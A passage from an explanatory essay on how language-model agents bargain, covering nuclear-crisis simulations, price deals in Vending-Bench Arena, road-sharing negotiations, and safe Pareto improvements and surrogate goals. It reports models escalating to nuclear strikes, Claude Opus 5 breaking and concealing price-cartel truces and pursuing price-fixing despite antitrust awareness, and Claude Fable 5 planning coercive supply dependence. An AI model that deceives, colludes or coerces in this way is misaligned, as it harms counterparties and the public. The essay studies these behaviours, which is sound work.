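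Payne also reports that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible, based on games that models played against copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Two copies of Gemini, which rated each other's credibility as low, reached the nuclear part on turn 1. Each model played only one such game, so the evidence for a general effect of credibility is weak. The copies of GPT-5.2 may have avoided escalating because each found the other's restraint credible.

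### What yielding was worth

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return to the starting positions (45 moves, or 7%). Payne suggests that training may have made conceding hard to learn, or that the models expected any concession to ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding earned them nothing.

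In each turn, the side that chose the higher move gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side won outright once it was 5 points ahead. Suppose A makes a nuclear threat (350 on the ladder) while B mounts a full-scale conventional assault (80). A gains territory from a gap of 270. If B had complied by pulling back slightly (−25), the gap would have been 375 and B would have lost more. The only concession that ended the crisis was complete surrender.

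The two sides had nothing to bargain over in Nash's sense. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but only territory counted towards victory, so one side's gain was the other's loss and no settlement could leave both better off. The main exception was all-out nuclear war by both sides in the same turn, which ended the game in mutual destruction.

The rules also rewarded one kind of threat directly. Targeting the other side's cities and demanding surrender counted as 350 before either side had used a nuclear weapon and 850 afterwards, compared with 450 for a limited nuclear strike. Claude reached 850 in 64% of its games and never went higher. Payne thinks Claude set this limit itself. He may be right, but the threat also brought Claude most of the territory it could have gained from an all-out attack.

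The scenarios also discouraged conceding. In one, the models read that backing down would make their allies defect; in another, that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation; and in a third, that defeat would end their nation's independence and that they had to consider all options. Payne argues that this framing didn't determine the results, because the models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. That is a good reason to think the framing doesn't explain the differences between the models, but the framing could still explain why none of the three conceded.

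### Deadlines and accidents

Twelve of the games had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for 40 turns. The table shows each model's wins against the other two models and the average level of its moves on the ladder.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average move without a deadline | Average move with a deadline |
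|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. We would expect this if we reason backwards from the last turn. The other side has no chance to retaliate, so fear of retaliation no longer restrains a side that is about to lose everything.

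As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines may not be the whole cause, because he didn't vary them separately from the scenarios. Both scenarios in which a model's state faced destruction had deadlines, while the test of alliance leadership did not.

Some escalation was accidental. The simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps higher and revealed the change only to the side that had made the move. This happened in 18 of the 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks resulted from such changes to lower moves by GPT-5.2, while Gemini chose the third deliberately. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. Such a message might not have helped, since a side that had escalated on purpose could have sent it too.

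### Price agreements between vending machines

Unlike Payne's two sides, the agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, can make deals, though nobody enforces them. In the July 2026 runs, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each ran a vending business for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street.

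Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a price agreement among three models. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose the three sell a total of 30 bottles a day, and every customer goes to the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and earns $6.50. At $2.14, Sol sells all 30 and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others notice the next day and start a price war that wipes out all profits, Sol is worse off after two days. But if Sol could hide the lower price for a week, the price war would have to last 14 days to cancel the gain. A seller that expects to compete for a year should therefore keep to the agreement if the others can watch its prices, and has more reason to cheat if they can't.

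Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Andon Labs' count in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both rivals undercut it.

No court would have enforced these agreements in real life either, because price-fixing is illegal. Opus 5 recognised at one point that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. It later moved towards similar schemes anyway, including proposals to divide up products or set minimum prices.

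Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is only an offer at first, because a rival that can still buy from its old supplier is no worse off for refusing. It becomes coercive once the rival depends on the discount, because Opus 5 can then harm it by stopping the supply. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier test in which another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, planned to create this kind of dependence, writing of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain."

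The July results come from only six runs, too few to rank the models reliably. The models also recognized that they were in a simulation, which may have led them to treat a broken promise as a move in a game. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't find this reassuring. According to TechFeed, he argues that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business the way people can tell a video game from real life.

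### Sharing a road

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) examines a dispute in which agents could not break a deal. One agent represented all the self-driving cars on a road, and the other all the human drivers. Each claimed a share of the road space and got it if the two claims added up to 100% or less.

The agents had five rounds, and each round of delay cut the value of the result by 10%. If they never agreed, they shared the road in proportion to each side's traffic density. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. They reached a deal in 750 of 1,080 trials. Pairs told to be fair almost always agreed, while pairs told to be aggressive agreed about 31% of the time.

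Zhou and colleagues had the same model sort every message into one of six categories. A message was a threat only if the agent said it would make the other side's situation worse unless the other side gave way, as in "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." Mentioning that the talks might fail counted as a threat only if the agent used this as leverage. Telling the other side to lower its claim was a push, and calling the claim unreasonable was a dismissal. The other three categories were acknowledging the other side's point, giving reasons, and ignoring what the other side had said.

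Agents rarely made threats. Only 16 of the 4,958 private notes they wrote before their public messages contained one. Threats were more common in the public messages themselves. The published percentages imply that agents made about 160 public threats when their private notes showed only an intention to push, and those cases alone account for about 3% of all turns. Zhou and colleagues considered threats too rare to conclude whether they worked.

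Agents lowered their claims after 52% of pushes in trials that ended in a deal and after 24% in trials that didn't. This difference doesn't show whether pushing works, because agents with incompatible claims can reach a deal only if at least one lowers its claim.

A threat to claim more was also weak under these rules, because once two claims were incompatible, raising one further did no extra harm by itself. The agents could hurt each other only by delaying or by letting the talks fail, and the fallback limited how much either could lose.

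In one failed negotiation, the fallback was 78% of the road for the self-driving cars and 22% for the human drivers. Over five rounds, the cars' agent lowered its claim from 85% to 65%, while the drivers' agent raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The drivers' agent spoke second, so it could have secured a deal in the last round by claiming 35%. It claimed 50% instead, which left the drivers with the fallback of 22%.

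The cars' agent had made a mistake of its own by asking for less than its fallback. It had also urged the other side to settle to avoid "an allocation dictated by outdated traffic models", although that allocation was better for the cars than its own proposal. In its private note, the drivers' agent called this warning a threat and resolved to resist it.

### Losses, future meetings and enforcement

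| Setting | What conflict did to an agent | Future meetings | Enforcement of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne's crises | Weakened its forces, which did not count towards victory | Up to 40 turns, or until a deadline | None, and no deal could benefit both sides |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Reduced its profits | Throughout a simulated year | None |
| Zhou and colleagues' road | Reduced its result by 10% a round, then left it with its fallback | Up to five rounds | Automatic |

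Bargaining theory explains some of the differences between these settings. The vending agents could gain by breaking their agreements, while the driving agents had no opportunity to break any. In the nuclear games, refusing to concede was the best way to keep territory, and GPT-5.2 had the most reason to take risks on the last turn.

Other results are harder to explain. The driving agents knew the fallbacks and the effect of delay, so they should have agreed in the first round, yet aggressive pairs usually failed to agree. When both sides had equally dense traffic, an even split should have been obvious, but the agents agreed only 57.5% of the time, less often than when one side had denser traffic. The vending agents expected to compete for a year, which should have made them more careful about breaking promises.

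The rules also don't explain why different models behaved so differently under them. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and, as far as the company could find, used none of their deceptive tactics. It also performed worse on the benchmark. Bargaining theory takes each side's preferences and beliefs as given, while a language model's depend on its training and instructions. Even a model's past behaviour can mislead. After GPT-5.2 had made threats and held back for 18 turns, Gemini predicted another conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear strikes.

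## Making failed threats less harmful

When an agent refuses a threat that the other side is bound to carry out, both lose. Better predictions would make this rarer, but agents will still sometimes misjudge each other, as Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2. Another approach is to change in advance what happens when threats and demands fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement if no side does worse than it would have without the change, however the bargaining would have gone.

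### Replacing a war with a harmless clash

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to yield the desert or send its army to demand it. The table shows Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

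The countries could also do without armies and send only their leaders to make demands. If both leaders demanded the desert, there would be no war and each country would get 1. Normally neither country would risk going without an army, because an armed neighbour could invade it.

In the safe Pareto improvement, each parliament tells its commission to raise no army and rewards it as if a clash between the two leaders were as bad as a war, provided the other parliament does the same. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same rewards. If they would have gone to war, two leaders now claim the desert and each country gets 1 instead of −3. If one side would have yielded, it still yields and gets 0, while the other gets 2.

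The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if the commissions took the clash less seriously because they knew it was harmless.

Neither country could lose from the change, so nobody has to estimate how likely war is. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. With other odds, the gain would be different.

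A country that is sure the other will yield can still accept the new instructions, since it loses nothing by them if it is right. But if both countries were this confident, their parliaments would reject a compromise such as tossing a coin for the desert. The coin toss would also give each country 1 on average, but each would expect 2 from leaving the matter to its commission. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each side would also have a reason to claim such confidence even if it didn't feel it. The new instructions also don't require the two countries to share an idea of fairness, which Stastny's separately trained agents lacked.

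An outsider who sets the rules can reason in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses this reasoning to compare sets of rules without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

### Surrogate goals

A victim of threats can sometimes make such a change alone by giving its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the victim doesn't really care about, meant to draw threats away from things it does care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the center, a research organisation, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, in 2017. Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and so comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere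 exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere instead.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent decide how to respond, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the advertisements would do Bob $500 of damage.

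| What happens | Bob's result | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent yields to either threat | −$200 | +$200 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$500 | −$100 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns the money | $0 | −$100 |

If the agent yields 70% of the time, Alice can expect $110 from either threat. Bob can expect to lose $290 if she threatens advertisements but only $140 if she threatens to burn money. The whole difference comes from the 30% of cases where the agent refuses.

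The agent must sometimes pay $200 to prevent something that wouldn't hurt Bob, because if it always refused when Alice threatened to burn money, she would go back to threatening advertisements. Bob therefore remains as easy to extort as before, and if his agent always yielded, the surrogate goal would gain him nothing. Alice is no worse off either, so she has no reason to oppose the surrogate goal, whereas she would have reason to oppose a policy of refusing all threats.

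### What has to match

Alice will switch to the new threat only if it works at least as well for her. If Bob's agent yielded to money-burning threats 60% of the time instead of 70%, she could expect only $80 from them and would keep threatening him with advertisements. If it yielded 80% of the time, she could expect $140, but other people might start threatening Bob too. Someone who would gain only $40 from his leaving would lose $2 on average by threatening him if his agent yielded 70% of the time, but would gain $12 if it yielded 80% of the time.

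Threats against the surrogate goal must also cost as much to carry out as threats against the original goal. If burning just $50 had the same effect on the agent, threats would again become more profitable. Baumann notes that threatening to create a platinum sphere might be more attractive than making a death threat simply because death threats are illegal. He recommends making the surrogate as attractive to threaten as the original goal. A more attractive target would encourage extortion, while a less attractive one might lead threateners to punish the change by attacking what the victim really values.

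An exact match leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could also make his agent slightly less willing to yield to the original threat. If the agent yielded to that threat 69% of the time, Alice could expect $107 from making it and would prefer the threat to burn money. However, an opponent who overlooked the surrogate would then face an agent that refused more often than Bob wanted.

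Alice must also believe that the agent has the new goal. Baumann points out that an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who knows about the goal can use it against the agent. He suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start.

The surrogate goal should not affect anything else the agent does. A goal about platinum spheres of an exact size is a good choice because hardly anyone would make one except to threaten the agent. The goal could also stay inactive until someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

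### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, could treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. The test had 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

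The models' ordinary behaviour made surrogate goals hard to test. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement, because the model would only have to refuse both kinds of threat. Models also gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as they gave in to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from human writing, in which someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves probably has a reason to think the other person would mind. They therefore gave the models detailed instructions to ignore harmless threats and yield to severe, credible ones. The rates at which the models gave in partly reflect these instructions, so they don't show how the models would behave without them.

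The researchers then tried four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- They explained surrogate goals in a prompt and asked the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- They used three separate prompts. The first asked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, the second asked for a translation into an ordinary threat, and the third asked for a response to the translation alone.
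- They used the same three prompts, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Because the prompts are separate, the model decides whether to yield without being told that the threat is harmless. It might be less likely to yield if it had that information.

To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues collected 20 responses to each version of a scenario. They compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one, squared the difference, and averaged the squares over all scenarios. They also corrected for chance, since a model that yields to one threat 14 times out of 20 and to the other 12 times may be treating them the same. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

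Fine-tuning matched the responses best, with the three-prompt method a close second and the single prompt much worse. However, only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused so many translations that the three-prompt method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 also learned better from its own responses than from those of the more capable GPT-4.

The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, the models could stop money from burning, but nobody was making a threat. With three prompts, their behaviour changed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. It changed by about 9 points with fine-tuning, and by more than 10 with the single prompt if the models had to answer without reasoning first. The single prompt also substantially lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some general tests, apparently because the model refused more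 questions. With three prompts, a model that detects no surrogate threat just answers the original question, so its behaviour should change little.

These results cover only the victim's side. No threatener in the experiment chose between two threats, so we don't know whether a surrogate goal would have drawn threats away. The models could only yield or refuse, whereas a real business might respond to negative advertisements by running its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

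### Renegotiating after a clash

Two agents can also lose a deal without any threats, by making incompatible demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose a remedy for agents that can read each other's code. Each agent keeps the program it would have used anyway, as its default, and adds a procedure for renegotiation:

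1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, use the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what would happen if both sides used their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, carry out the improvement. If they don't, use the default.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own favourite, they don't meet and both get nothing. With renegotiation, they can insist just as firmly and still meet in the third slot.

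An agent has its own reason to add this procedure. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the agent does what it would have done without the procedure. If both sides propose the same improvement, the agent gains. The argument assumes that the other side won't treat the agent worse for being willing to renegotiate, and that an agent that expects the same result either way will choose to renegotiate.

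But the two agents may want different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, and one is chosen from the overlap. A program can make its set depend on the other program, so that it doesn't offer a modest deal to an opponent that would have accepted a deal more favorable to the program. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each agent then has a reason to accept at least the outcome in which each side gets the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient deal.

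The share of the loss this recovers depends on the game. The table compares the guaranteed result with an even split when the two sides are equally strong.

| Game | Each side's result after a clash | Guaranteed result | Even split | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Locking in 70 of 100 hours, or staying flexible | 0 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Any division of 100 hours | 0 | 0 | 50 | None |
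| Any division of 100 hours, where a clash also does each side 40 hours' worth of damage | −40 | 0 | 50 | 44% |

In the second game, the efficient deals are 70 and 30, 50 and 50, or 30 and 70, so each side is guaranteed 30 hours, although 40 hours go unused. In the third game, one side could get nothing even in an efficient deal, so the guarantee is no better than a fallback of zero. The guarantee helps most when conflict would leave both sides worse off than complete surrender.

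DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents with certain beliefs would offer no more than this. If A also offered B a better deal after a clash, B would have a reason to reject the outcomes A likes best and wait for that deal.

The proof has weaknesses. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in a research agenda that the second, set-based procedure needs reworking, because it offers the guaranteed outcome unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The published results also assume that the agents commit independently of each other, which rules out races to commit first. The center reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but says this needs more careful checking.

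### Cheaper conflict and harder demands

If a clash does less harm, agents may risk one more often. In the 70-hour game without renegotiation, each agent locks in its demand 40% of the time and averages 42 hours. If they kept locking at that rate but got 30 hours each after a clash, their average would rise to 46.8. But if they know they will get 30 hours after a clash, locking is never worse than staying flexible. Both would then lock every time and get 30 hours each, 12 fewer than they averaged without the safety measure.

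A safe Pareto improvement is defined by comparing results for given original strategies, but agents may choose different strategies once they expect the improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It proposes that an agent take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more.

The center describes two versions of this condition. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The stronger one also requires this to be the demand the agent would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side would stay out, meets only the weaker version. If the other side does stay out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely.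 The center leaves open which version agents need.

The effect of a surrogate goal depends on whether Bob's agent adopts it before or after Bob fixes his demands. If the agent adopts the goal first, it dislikes Alice burning money as much as it dislikes the advertisements, so it has no new reason to provoke her. If Bob fixes his demands first, he may ask for more because he knows that a refused threat won't hurt him.

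Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose an arrangement under which each side still loses as much from a clash. In their version of chicken, two players clash if both hold firm, and each loses 9. Otherwise they get 6 between them. They agree to settle any clash peacefully, which yields 6 in total, but to pay an outsider 24, so each still ends up with −9. Before they play, they sell the outsider the right to this payment. If each player holds firm one time in six, they clash one time in 36, so the right is worth two thirds of a unit. Each player therefore gains a third of a unit whatever happens, and has the same reason as before to avoid a clash.

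The buyer must have no influence over the game. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also shouldn't learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes and found that letting the players pay each other greatly increased how often their method produced a safe Pareto improvement. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the players could use them to shift gains from one to the other.

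### When the other side ignores the surrogate or can't check it

Alice may still threaten the original goal, either because she doesn't understand the surrogate goal or because she has a cheaper way to cause real harm. If she owned a newspaper and could run the advertisements for $50, she could expect $125 from threatening to run them but only $110 from threatening to burn $100. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies this kind of private information as a major obstacle, because Bob often can't tell how attractive each threat is to Alice.

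Baumann argues that if the threatener, Alice, doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, the victim, Bob, is no worse off than before, since his agent still responds to ordinary threats. This holds only if Bob hasn't also made his agent less willing to yield to ordinary threats. Alice could also threaten both the surrogate goal and the original goal to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that Alice can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

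Verification is harder for renegotiation. To rule out inflated demands, B must know what A would have demanded if B had refused to take part. B can't observe this once it has agreed, but DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it can find out by reading A's code. A surrogate goal might require less verification, because Alice might need to check only that Bob's agent has the goal and makes its own decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open question.

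*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the sides can verify afterwards. In the desert dispute, each country could check that the other had raised no army. It would be much harder to check whether the other's commission had claimed the desert only because it knew there would be no war.
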